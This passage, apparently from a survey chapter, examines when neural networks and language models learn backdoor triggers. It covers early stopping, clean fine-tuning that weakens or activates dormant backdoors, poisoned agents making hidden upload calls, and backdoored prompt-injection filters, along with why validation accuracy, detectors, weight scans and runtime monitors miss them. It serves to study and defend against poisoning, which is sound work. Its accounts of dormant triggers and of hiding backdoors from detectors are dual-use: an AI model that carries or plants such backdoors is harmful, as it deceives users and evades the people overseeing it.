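If a network learns the trigger after the ordinary task, stopping early can produce a useful model whose backdoor doesn't work yet, even if the trainer doesn't know whether the data are poisoned. Training longer on clean data often weakens a backdoor, but sometimes leaves it intact or even activates it.

### Early stopping on a sentiment classifier

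Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested early stopping in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", which was meant to make the model classify negative sentences as positive. They added up to 50 poisoned examples to a training set of 67,439 (at most 0.07%).

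Training was at first done in the usual way and stopped when validation accuracy peaked. With 50 poisoned examples that contained the title, the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 negative test sentences was 100%. The poison lowered validation accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

During training, validation accuracy rose quickly and then largely levelled off, while the ASR rose gradually. Stopping before the validation peak therefore left a weaker backdoor but also a less accurate model. Wallace and colleagues call this a moderate defence. The loss of accuracy depends on when training stops, and they point out that a defender has no good way to choose that point, because nobody can measure the ASR of an unknown attack.

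The slow rise in ASR fits the earlier learning-time calculation. Fewer than one in a thousand training examples contained the trigger, and pretraining had probably given RoBERTa much of what it needed for the ordinary task. But the curve covers only one trigger phrase, so it doesn't show how common such a lag is.

Wallace and colleagues also tried to find poisoned examples that never mention the title. Training on 50 of these gave an ASR of 49%. When they ranked the training examples from least to most probable under a language model, the first 622, or about 9% of the data, included only 18 of the 50. When they ranked them by similarity to misclassified test sentences, they found 42 after inspecting 1,555 examples. Unlike early stopping, both methods require the defender to inspect examples, and the second also requires knowing the trigger.

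### When an earlier stop helps

In the invented ten-epoch run from the definition of lag, stopping earlier lowers both the ASR and clean accuracy. Stopping at epoch 7, when clean accuracy first reaches 92%, gives a model with an ASR of 78%. At epoch 5, accuracy is 90% and the ASR is 20%, and at epoch 4 they are 88% and 9%.

Early stopping works here only because the backdoor lags behind clean accuracy. If the ASR had already passed 90% at epoch 2, the trainer would have had to stop at epoch 1, when clean accuracy was 55%. Image networks trained from scratch on strong triggers usually learn the trigger before the clean task. Unlike early stopping, defences that isolate and unlearn poisoned samples can make use of this order.

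Stopping early may not help even when training starts from a pretrained model. *HalluProbe* (2026) reports that, across several attacks on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, the attack success rate (ASR) levelled off within about three epochs, the default length of fine-tuning. Stopping at epoch 3 instead of later would have made almost no difference. Stopping even earlier would have helped only if the model was already good at its ordinary task.

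Stopping early can even make the outcome worse, as it would have for the code summariser whose backdoor faded after epoch 4.

### Why the trainer can't tell which case applies

A trainer who doesn't know the trigger has to choose a stopping point from clean accuracy and the training loss. In the two-weight model, the trigger is independent of the clean features, so the equation for a clean feature contains neither the trigger's amplitude $m$ nor its share $p$ of the data. The clean accuracy curve is therefore the same whether the backdoor forms early, late or not at all.

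This table shows each feature's share of its full effect when training stops at different times. Every feature starts at 0.1%, and τ is again the inverse of the learning rate.

| Feature | Stop at 5τ | Stop at 50τ | Stop at 500τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, strength 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger, $m=10$, $p=10\%$ | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger, $m=1$, $p=10\%$ | 0.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Trigger, $m=1$, $p=1\%$ | 0.1% | 0.3% | 96% |

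Stopping at 5τ instead of 50τ prevents the backdoor when a faint trigger is in a tenth of the data. It doesn't prevent the backdoor when the trigger is conspicuous, and it is unnecessary when the faint trigger is in only a hundredth of the data. Clean accuracy is the same in all three cases. The training loss differs somewhat, but without a clean run for comparison, the trainer can't tell whether a higher loss comes from poisoned examples or from clean ones that are hard to fit.

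The trainer could stop training as early as possible, but this would reduce accuracy on clean data. An attacker who expects early stopping can also use a stronger trigger or poison more of the data. The Lazy Defense leaves the trainer with the same problem.

### Poisons that reduce accuracy

Validation accuracy is a much better guide when the attacker wants to ruin the model's ordinary performance. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained networks for 100 epochs on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each version contained slightly altered training images with their original labels, so that the network would learn from the alterations instead of the content and fail on clean images.

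They compared each network's final accuracy on clean test images with its highest accuracy at any epoch:

| Alteration | Highest accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise, 250 optimisation steps | 57.3 | 8.2 |
| Adversarial noise, 100 optimisation steps | 45.0 | 11.6 |
| Noise that makes each image easier to fit | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Four coloured regions, the same for a whole class | 24.5 | 11.5 |

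The 250-step noise was a state-of-the-art poison at the time. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it as seven times less effective when training stops at epoch 8, because accuracy is then 57.3% instead of 8.2%. That ratio overstates the recovery. If a clean network reached 93%, for example, the poison would still lower accuracy by 36 points with early stopping, compared with 85 without it, making it only about 2.4 times less effective.

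Networks that learned the poison faster, measured by the first epoch with a training loss below 0.5, tended to reach a lower peak accuracy, so they had no good early checkpoint. Early stopping therefore worked less well against the 100-step noise than against the 250-step noise, even though networks trained on the 100-step noise had a higher final accuracy. Similarly, if a network learns a backdoor trigger before it learns the main task, no checkpoint is both useful and free of the backdoor.

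Many trainers already keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they would apply this defence even without knowing about the attack. They need clean validation images, because accuracy could stay high on images with the attack's alterations. Clean validation images don't help them choose a checkpoint when the attack is a backdoor, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy on those images.

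### Further training on clean data

A model's owner may keep fine-tuning it on new data after release. If the new data are clean, nothing reinforces the backdoor during this training. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) measures how long the backdoor then lasts.

A small image network was trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, with 10% of that half poisoned using BadNets, Blend or WaNet. The attack success rate was at least 99%. The network was then fine-tuned 15 times on clean images, with the colours shifted a little further each time to imitate changing conditions. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the images were rotated by another four degrees at each update.

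Li and colleagues define survivability as the largest number of updates after poisoning stops during which the ASR stays above a chosen level, here 50%. For all three attacks, the ASR fell gradually over the updates while clean accuracy stayed about the same, so a trainer who watched only clean accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor or its disappearance.

They also prove that enough clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor from a model with a single best solution. The distance between the poisoned solution and the clean one is at most

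$$\|\theta_{\text{poisoned}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_{\text{clean}})\|}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_c}$$

where $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, $L_p$ the loss on poisoned samples, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_c$ describe how sharply the poisoned and clean losses curve. If the two curve equally, the limit is proportional to the poisoning rate, and so is the number of fine-tuning steps in the proof. Poison at 10% would then take ten times as many steps to remove as poison at 1%.

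The neural networks followed this pattern only at low poisoning rates. As the poisoning rate increased, survivability rose, then declined and eventually reached zero for every attack and dataset. The proof can't account for this because it assumes a single good solution, whereas deep networks have many. It also assumes that the clean data come from the original distribution, but the images in the experiments kept changing. Larger changes between updates made the backdoor fade faster.

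Backdoors that the researchers planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those they planted in a later update. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer, and WaNet, which had the least visible trigger of the three, lasted the shortest time.

The learning rate mattered more than the number of clean epochs. Li and colleagues describe adding epochs to each update as an inefficient and unstable way to shorten the backdoor's life. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the backdoor's survivability to zero, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 15 updates fell from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero within each update removed the backdoor in a single update in most cases, and clean accuracy was still 91% at the end.

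A partly faded backdoor can be harder to detect than a fresh one. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, looks for a small pattern that sends nearly all inputs to one class. It flags a model if its anomaly score is above 2. To look for a backdoor that works only half the time, Li and colleagues lowered the required success rate to 50%. Clean models then scored 2.27 on average, so the detector would have flagged many of them.

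### How many honest steps a backdoor survives

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, count survival in single training steps. Their model owner assigns each step to one of many outside trainers, some of them malicious. They use the term absorption for the weakening of a backdoor by honest steps, and they define two quantities:

- The injection lifespan is the number of consecutive poisoned steps needed to implant the backdoor.
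- The absorption lifespan is the largest number of consecutive honest steps that the backdoor can survive with its ASR still at or above a chosen level.

For a BadNets attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with 30% poison in each malicious batch and a required attack success rate of 50%, the injection lifespan was set at 2 steps and the absorption lifespan at 27. Two poisoned steps in a row could implant a backdoor that took 28 clean steps to remove. These numbers apply only to this set-up, and the attack success rate faded much more slowly in the Pythia runs of Souly and colleagues.

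Honest steps help only if they come in long enough runs. Seddik and colleagues assume that a single poisoned step restores an active backdoor to full strength. If a share $q$ of the steps is honest and $A$ is the absorption lifespan, the average number of steps before the backdoor fades is

$$\frac{1-q^{A+1}}{(1-q)\,q^{A+1}}$$

With $A=27$, this formula gives:

| Share of honest steps | Average steps until the backdoor fades |
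|---|---|
| 100% | 28 |
| 99% | 33 |
| 90% | 181 |
| 50% | About 540 million |

In this model, a few poisoned training steps can keep a backdoor active for a long time. After it fades, a malicious trainer can implant it again.

The experiments support this for a group in which half the trainers were malicious. Honest steps repeatedly suppressed the backdoor, but it kept coming back, and the ASR was 99.5% after 10,000 steps. A test during one of the dips would have shown a low ASR shortly before the backdoor returned.

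Seddik and colleagues then had the owner check 10% of the steps, with a 90% chance of detecting a malicious one, and select a trainer less often each time it was caught. The final ASR was 7.2%, and clean accuracy was about 80% with or without the checks. Absorption doesn't fully explain this result, because the checks also gradually removed the malicious trainers from the schedule.

### Backdoors that survive later training

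Clean training can remove a backdoor only if it changes the parts of the network that the backdoor depends on. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) studies networks that learn a series of tasks, with methods that help them remember earlier ones. It compares ordinary backdoors planted in the first task with two new attacks that target stable parts of the network.

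For an image network that learned five tasks, these were the average ASRs under one of the memory methods:

| Attack | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| BadNets | 75 |
| Dynamic trigger | 74 |
| Clean-label trigger | 73 |
| Persistent attack through the loss calculation | 92 |
| Persistent attack through one task's training | 90 |

The ordinary attacks became much less successful over the tasks, which their averages don't show. In an example with another memory method, they failed between the second and fourth tasks, while the persistent attacks kept a high attack success rate (ASR) throughout. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks, the persistent attack through one task's training had an average ASR of 93.4% and a low of 85%, on the last task.

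These attackers must either control the training of one task or alter the code that calculates the loss, which takes more access than adding poisoned samples to a dataset. The memory methods are designed to limit forgetting, so the backdoors might fade faster under ordinary fine-tuning. But the ordinary backdoors faded under the same methods, so the methods alone don't explain why these backdoors lasted longer.

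A backdoor can also pass to a new model through clean data. In distillation on clean inputs, the student normally doesn't pick up a conventional backdoor, because the training data doesn't include the teacher's response to the trigger. The backdoor in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) is triggered by a property that some clean inputs already have. The teacher therefore gives the attacker's output on those inputs, and the student learns to do the same.

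### Backdoors that later training activates

Ordinary fine-tuning can turn an inactive backdoor into an active one. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with CLIP, a pretrained model that connects images with text. The attacker is the model's provider, who prepares the weights before release. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean images, 16 per class in most of the experiments.

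The table compares their attack with BadNets on five datasets that the attacker had not used. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Dataset | BadNets before fine-tuning | BadNets after | Dormant backdoor before | Dormant backdoor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.2 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 99.2 |
| Flowers102 | 99.5 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 99.2 |
| Food101 | 99.8 | 40.2 | 0.61 | 99.6 |
| OxfordPets | 99.4 | 57.0 | 0.12 | 99.6 |
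| SUN397 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 0.24 | 99.7 |

The same kind of clean fine-tuning weakened one backdoor and activated the other. Across these tests and a second set on unseen classes, the dormant backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.11% and 0.92% before fine-tuning and between 99.16% and 99.98% afterwards. Clean accuracy was a poor indicator of the backdoor. On Caltech101, the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 95.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 96.3% for a model without a backdoor.

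Longer fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor in one test by Li and colleagues. Increasing the number of epochs from 20 to 50 changed the attack success rate (ASR) only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The ASR also stayed above 94% when they changed the optimiser, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method. These measurements come from before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show when the backdoor became active within the run.

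*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar danger in language models. The compromised models appeared harmless at release but behaved adversarially after users fine-tuned them on their own data, for example by instruction tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning itself sets off the behaviour and the input needs no trigger, so this is not a backdoor in the strict sense.

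Tests run before fine-tuning can easily miss dormant backdoors. Li and colleagues tried seven detection methods on their dormant model, and none flagged it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes similar results for an attack called BadBone. Most of its poisoned models passed six published defences, and two of these defences rated all six models as clean. These tools look for abnormal responses to trigger-like inputs, which a dormant backdoor doesn't produce.

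Some of these attacks require the attacker to anticipate the user's task. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker must also collect a small dataset that resembles that task's data. Li and colleagues' attack needed only a large public image collection, so it threatens more users.

Deleting training data can also activate a backdoor. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), some of the attacker's samples keep the backdoor inactive until the attacker requests their deletion and the model's owner removes their influence from the model.

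A low ASR therefore applies only to the checkpoint that the researcher tested. On Caltech101, the dormant model had an ASR of 0.13% at release and 99.2% after the user fine-tuned it on clean data.

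## What validation accuracy can and cannot rule out

Most trainers judge a checkpoint by its accuracy on a validation set. What they can learn from it about a backdoor depends on how often the trigger occurs in that set. Suppose a share $q$ of the validation inputs contains the trigger and does not already belong to the target class. Let $A_T$ be the accuracy on these inputs and $A_0$ the accuracy on all the others. The measured accuracy is then

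$$A = (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,A_T$$

When the backdoor becomes active, $A_T$, the accuracy on triggered images, falls by at most 100 percentage points. If $A_0$, the accuracy on the other images, stays the same, the measured accuracy falls by at most $q$, the fraction of validation images that contain the trigger. With ten triggered images among 10,000, the drop is at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the test's random error (a standard deviation of about 0.26 points at 93% accuracy).

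A validation set normally contains no triggered inputs, so $q$ is zero and $A_T$ drops out of the formula. The same validation accuracy is then consistent with any attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to 100%.

The score does limit the ASR if the trigger is common enough. Mistakes on triggered inputs can't outnumber all mistakes, so

$$\text{ASR} \le \frac{1-A}{q}$$

At 93% accuracy, a trigger in 20% of the inputs can have an ASR of at most 35%, but a trigger in 7% or fewer could have an ASR of 100%. Few attackers would choose a trigger that appears in 20% of inputs. A date might be an exception, because *SilentCall* uses the year 2026 as its trigger, and that year would appear in every request of an up-to-date validation set. Accuracy limits the ASR only if the attacker's output counts as a mistake. In 95–97% of successful attacks, Pallakonda and colleagues' agents made the call the user wanted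 as well as the malicious one. A score that checks only for the wanted call would count nearly all of these as correct.

Both formulas also assume that the validation labels are correct. If the trainer holds out part of a poisoned dataset for validation, the triggered inputs in it carry the attacker's labels. In a dirty-label attack, a network that has learned the trigger predicts those labels and is scored as correct, so validation accuracy rises when the backdoor becomes active, by up to one percentage point at a poisoning rate of 1%. The trainer would probably mistake this rise for ordinary progress.

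### Harm from heavy poisoning

Poison can also lower $A_0$, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, but in *BadNets* this effect was tiny for handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks, each of which taught a network to read one digit as another when a single pixel in the corner was bright. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without poison, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. On triggered digits, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. Clean error rose with the share of poisoned images, so heavier poisoning is easier to notice. Still, Gu and colleagues conclude that validation alone is not enough to detect the attack.

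Their traffic-sign detectors lost more accuracy. The table gives results for three triggers, in per cent:

| | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy on speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Accuracy on warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
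| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoored detectors got worse at recognizing speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, but average accuracy hid most of the drop. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on that class fell by 12 points while the average fell by only 2.9. With the flower trigger, the average rose slightly. Per-class accuracy is therefore more informative, but only to a trainer who knows what a clean detector would have scored. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because there was only one detector per trigger.

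In later experiments on CIFAR-10, even extreme poisoning did little harm to clean accuracy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), poisoned 1%, 10% or 50% of the data with a patch, a blended pattern or a WaNet-style warp. Going from 1% to 50% lowered clean accuracy by only 0.65 to 0.85 percentage points, to about 93%.

A drop in clean accuracy is also weak evidence of when the backdoor became active, because false labels can lower clean accuracy before or after the network learns the trigger.

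### Why clean accuracy need not move at onset

In the two-weight model, learning the trigger leaves the clean features untouched because the two are independent. In a real network they share weights, so it matters whether a change that helps the backdoor also affects the ordinary task. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs. A small training step along the backdoor's gradient, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the clean loss by about

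$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx -\eta\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_b\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. At 90°, the clean loss does not change.

Zhang and colleagues measured this angle for 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, using batches of 1,024 images. They regard about 70° as practically orthogonal in a deep network. These are four of the attacks, with the cosine calculated from the angle at epoch 100:

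| Attack | Clean accuracy, epoch 10 (%) | ASR, epoch 10 (%) | Angle, epoch 10 | Clean accuracy, epoch 100 (%) | Angle, epoch 100 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71 | 100 | 72° | 94 | 79° | 0.19 |
| Blend | 78 | 100 | 61° | 94 | 73° | 0.30 |
| WaNet | 82 | 95 | 62° | 92 | 65° | 0.42 |
| Composite | 82 | 93 | 40° | 92 | 43° | 0.73 |

The composite attack's trigger combines ordinary image features, which may explain why its gradient overlaps so much with the clean gradient. Since the angles between the backdoor and clean gradients are all below 90°, a step that strengthens the backdoor also slightly lowers the clean loss, so there is no reason to expect clean accuracy to drop.

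These networks learned the trigger first, so the measurements don't cover backdoors that become active late in training. At epoch 10, all 13 attacks had a success rate of at least 93%, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82%. That includes WaNet, which looked like a candidate for a later onset in the cluster maps of Liu and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the gradients are exactly orthogonal, learning the clean task leaves an existing backdoor intact. With a late backdoor, the network learns the trigger after the clean task. The formula above applies to this order too, and the case is even stronger because $g_c$ is close to zero once the network has fitted the clean data. A small step then hardly changes the clean loss, whatever its angle to $g_c$. This explains why clean accuracy need not change when the network learns the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that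 accuracy will stay the same, because many small steps together can still change the clean loss.

### Two faulty inferences

Normal clean accuracy does not show that a model has no backdoor. If a score is equally likely with and without a backdoor, it should not change the estimated probability of one. Someone who estimated a 5% chance of a backdoor before validation should still estimate 5% afterwards.

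Lelle's prompt-injection filters come close to this case. A clean filter and one trained with 25 poisoned examples both had 95.7% accuracy. They also caught the same share of malicious prompts without the trigger, 91.7%. When the prompts contained the trigger, the clean filter let through 1.7% of the malicious ones, and the poisoned filter let through all of them.

A wider range of clean tests does not solve the problem. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their agents on 18 benchmarks, and the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models' averages ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. They also used four benchmarks of safety, bias and factual accuracy to compare the poisoned models with a model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, the two 8-billion-parameter models were within 0.3 points of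 each other. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, the poisoned models did better. The only sizeable gap was on a bias benchmark at one model size, and it could be due to chance because there was only one benign run.

The second mistake is to conclude from a low ASR at one checkpoint that the model will stay safe during further training. Poisoned samples still in the data continue to train the model to respond to the trigger, and even clean fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor.

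### What a direct test supports

A tester who knows the trigger can measure the ASR directly. Suppose the test uses $n$ independent triggered inputs and the attack never succeeds. If the true ASR were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Triggered inputs without a success | Upper limit on the ASR |
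|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lelle measured ASR on 60 malicious prompts, so the 0% result for a filter trained with three poisoned examples is compatible with a true ASR of almost 5%.

The inputs have to be independent. Three hundred crops of the same photograph, or 300 rewordings of one request, provide much less evidence than 300 separate examples. For a classifier, the tester also has to allow for ordinary errors. If a clean network gives the target label to 0.8% of images from other classes, there is a 91% chance that it will mislabel at least one of 300 inputs this way, which would look like a working backdoor. Testing the same inputs without the trigger provides a fair comparison.

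The limit applies only to the trigger that the tester used. One of Lelle's filters was trained with the trigger "RFC 8472", a reference to an internet standard. When the backdoor was fully developed, other RFC references also activated it, with an average ASR of 96%. References to other kinds of standards, in the same format, reached only 17%. A tester who guessed the format but not the letters "RFC" would have greatly underestimated the danger.

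Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and testing each on 300 inputs would take over 700 billion runs. The limit also applies only to the exact weights tested. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people who repackage released models in compressed form could add a backdoor at that stage.

### Backdoor detectors

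Defenders who don't know the trigger can use backdoor detectors. Some, like Neural Cleanse, search for a possible trigger. Others are classifiers trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, for example by statistics of their weights.

How well such detectors work depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested two search methods and one weight-based classifier on models that judge film reviews or recognise hate speech. They compared the usual amount of training on the poisoned data with weaker and stronger training. Weaker and stronger training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. On the hate-speech data, the weight-based classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Every model's clean accuracy was between 91% and 95%.

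Yan and colleagues explain the two failures differently. After weak training, the model has a high loss on the attacker's label even when the true trigger is present, so a search may find the trigger without identifying it as one. After strong training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so near matches don't help guide the search towards it. Strong training also moves the weights so far that they no longer resemble the examples used to train the classifier.

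The weakly trained models already had an ASR of about 70%, so the test did not cover models before onset. A search would probably do even worse at that stage because the trigger has so little effect. The detection rates cover only backdoored models, so they don't measure how often the detectors would flag clean ones.

Detectors can also miss fully developed backdoors. Zhang and colleagues ran three search-based detectors on CIFAR-10 networks with 14 different backdoors, nearly all with an attack success rate above 98%. All three detectors missed five of the backdoors, including WaNet and the composite attack.

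### Inspecting the data and tracking loss

The poison is in the training data from the start, so a defender who inspects the data doesn't have to wait for the backdoor to form. But many inspection methods look at the data through the trained network. Activation clustering groups training samples by the network's internal response to them, and a method called Spectre looks for statistical outliers among those responses. Zhang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 networks after 100 epochs. The table gives the share of poisoned samples each method caught and the share of clean ones it wrongly flagged, in per cent:

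| Attack | Clustering: caught | Clustering: wrongly flagged | Spectre: caught | Spectre: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Dynamic | 0 | 13.1 | 100 | 6.5 |
| WaNet | 100 | 2.9 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Reflection | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Composite | 0 | 18.8 | 80 | 6.6 |

Even good results leave many clean images to separate from the poisoned ones. If 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, a false-positive rate of 6.5% would flag about 3,200 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged image in seven would be poisoned. Spectre also flagged 6.5% of a dataset that contained no poison, so a flagged image is not evidence of an attack. On a traffic-sign dataset, its false-positive rate was nearly 30%.

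These methods work only if the network represents poisoned and clean samples differently. A network that has not yet learned the trigger may not do so. Because Zhang and colleagues used fully trained networks, their results don't show how well the methods work before the backdoor becomes active.

A defender can track the loss on each sample while the model is still training. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for samples whose loss falls quickly, but to find a late backdoor, the defender would have to look for samples whose loss stays high. These also include clean images with wrong labels or unusual content. The check could still give a warning before the backdoor becomes active, because a network can fit its poisoned samples before the trigger works on new inputs. The defender would then have to examine the suspicious samples directly.

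### Examining the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reads the trigger from a fine-tuned language model's weights, without running that model, by comparing them with the base model's weights. For a weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the change made by fine-tuning, and let $x(k)$ be the base model's input to that matrix for token $k$. The length of $\Delta W\,x(k)$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. Averaging this length over a group of matrices in one layer gives a score $\sigma(k)$.

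The raw score is of little use, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ in clean fine-tuned models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The token with the highest $z$ in any scanned layer is the suspected trigger. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

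The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models from two families. The 14 models shared six trigger phrases, so they are not 14 independent tests. When used only to detect whether a model had a backdoor, the first version also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. By the formula above, zero in six is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39%.

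The method requires the base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar reports that attackers who knew how the method worked could hide the trigger from its final ranking while keeping the attack success rate at 100%. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters.

The trace in the weights is separate from the working backdoor. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the attacker's attempt at concealment had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first, so a trace can outlast its backdoor. It is an open question whether a trace can also appear before the backdoor works, because Khilar scanned models only after fine-tuning.

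Larger models may be harder to check. Lelle used a simpler statistic, which measures how unevenly the size of the weight changes is spread across an adapter's parts. At 1.5 billion parameters, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. At 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one in only 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Differences between random seeds had become larger than those caused by the poison. The threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

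Pallakonda and colleagues took a different approach, which was to train a benign model with the suspect's recipe and compare how far each had moved from the base model. They measured the largest difference between the distributions of old and new weights in any part of the model:

| Model size | Benign model | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

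The benign 8-billion-parameter model had moved four times as far as the smaller poisoned one, so no single threshold would work for both. The defender also needs the correct training recipe, which the publisher may misstate. The comparison does not give a false-positive rate, which would require many benign models of each size. The backdoors in the poisoned models already had an attack success rate of at least 99.6%.

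### Testing and monitoring behaviour

Behavioural tests try to elicit the attacker's output without the exact trigger. Lelle's detector puts a range of short phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the filter lets each one through. It then checks whether any phrase's pass rate stands out from the rest and whether the average rate is high. On 34 adapters, it separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. These figures are probably optimistic because Lelle calibrated the detector on the same adapters.

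The threshold also worked for the larger model, but the weight statistic did not. With a different trigger made of common words, the search for an outlier failed completely when the test phrases didn't overlap with the trigger. The adapters had all completed training and differed in how much poison they had trained on, so the experiment did not test successive checkpoints. This kind of test can detect a backdoor only if the model already responds to something like the trigger.

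Pallakonda and colleagues used high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely outputs more likely. A temperature of 2 halves the differences between the model's scores. With only two possible outputs, this raises a probability of 0.001% to about 0.3%. The poisoned agents made the malicious call on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests when they always chose the most probable token, but on 2–4% at a temperature of 2. The benign models never made it in 12,000 attempts.

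The absence of false positives is unsurprising, because the test searched for the exact text of the attacker's upload command, which the benign models had not been trained on. A real defender would not know this text and would need a general way to recognise malicious calls. The classifier that Pallakonda and colleagues built for this purpose flagged 16% of legitimate calls, far more than the 2–4% of requests in which the backdoor's behaviour appeared.

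High-temperature sampling might still be useful before onset, because it can reveal a response too weak to appear when the model always picks the most probable token. Pallakonda and colleagues tested it only on finished agents.

Their runtime monitor checks what an agent does instead of looking for a backdoor in the model. The classifier screens every command before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The table shows its performance on 10,007 commands:

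| Set-up | Malicious commands caught (%) | Legitimate commands flagged (%) | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 16.35 | 4 ms |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100 | 1.73 | 520 ms |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94 | 0.73 | 658 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as judge | 100 | 0.67 | 1,990 ms |

All the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations, so a detection rate of 100% doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day.

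The monitor can block the first malicious command no matter when the backdoor becomes active, even if that happens only after the user fine-tunes the model. It works only for backdoors that act through commands, so it would not help against one that makes a detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.
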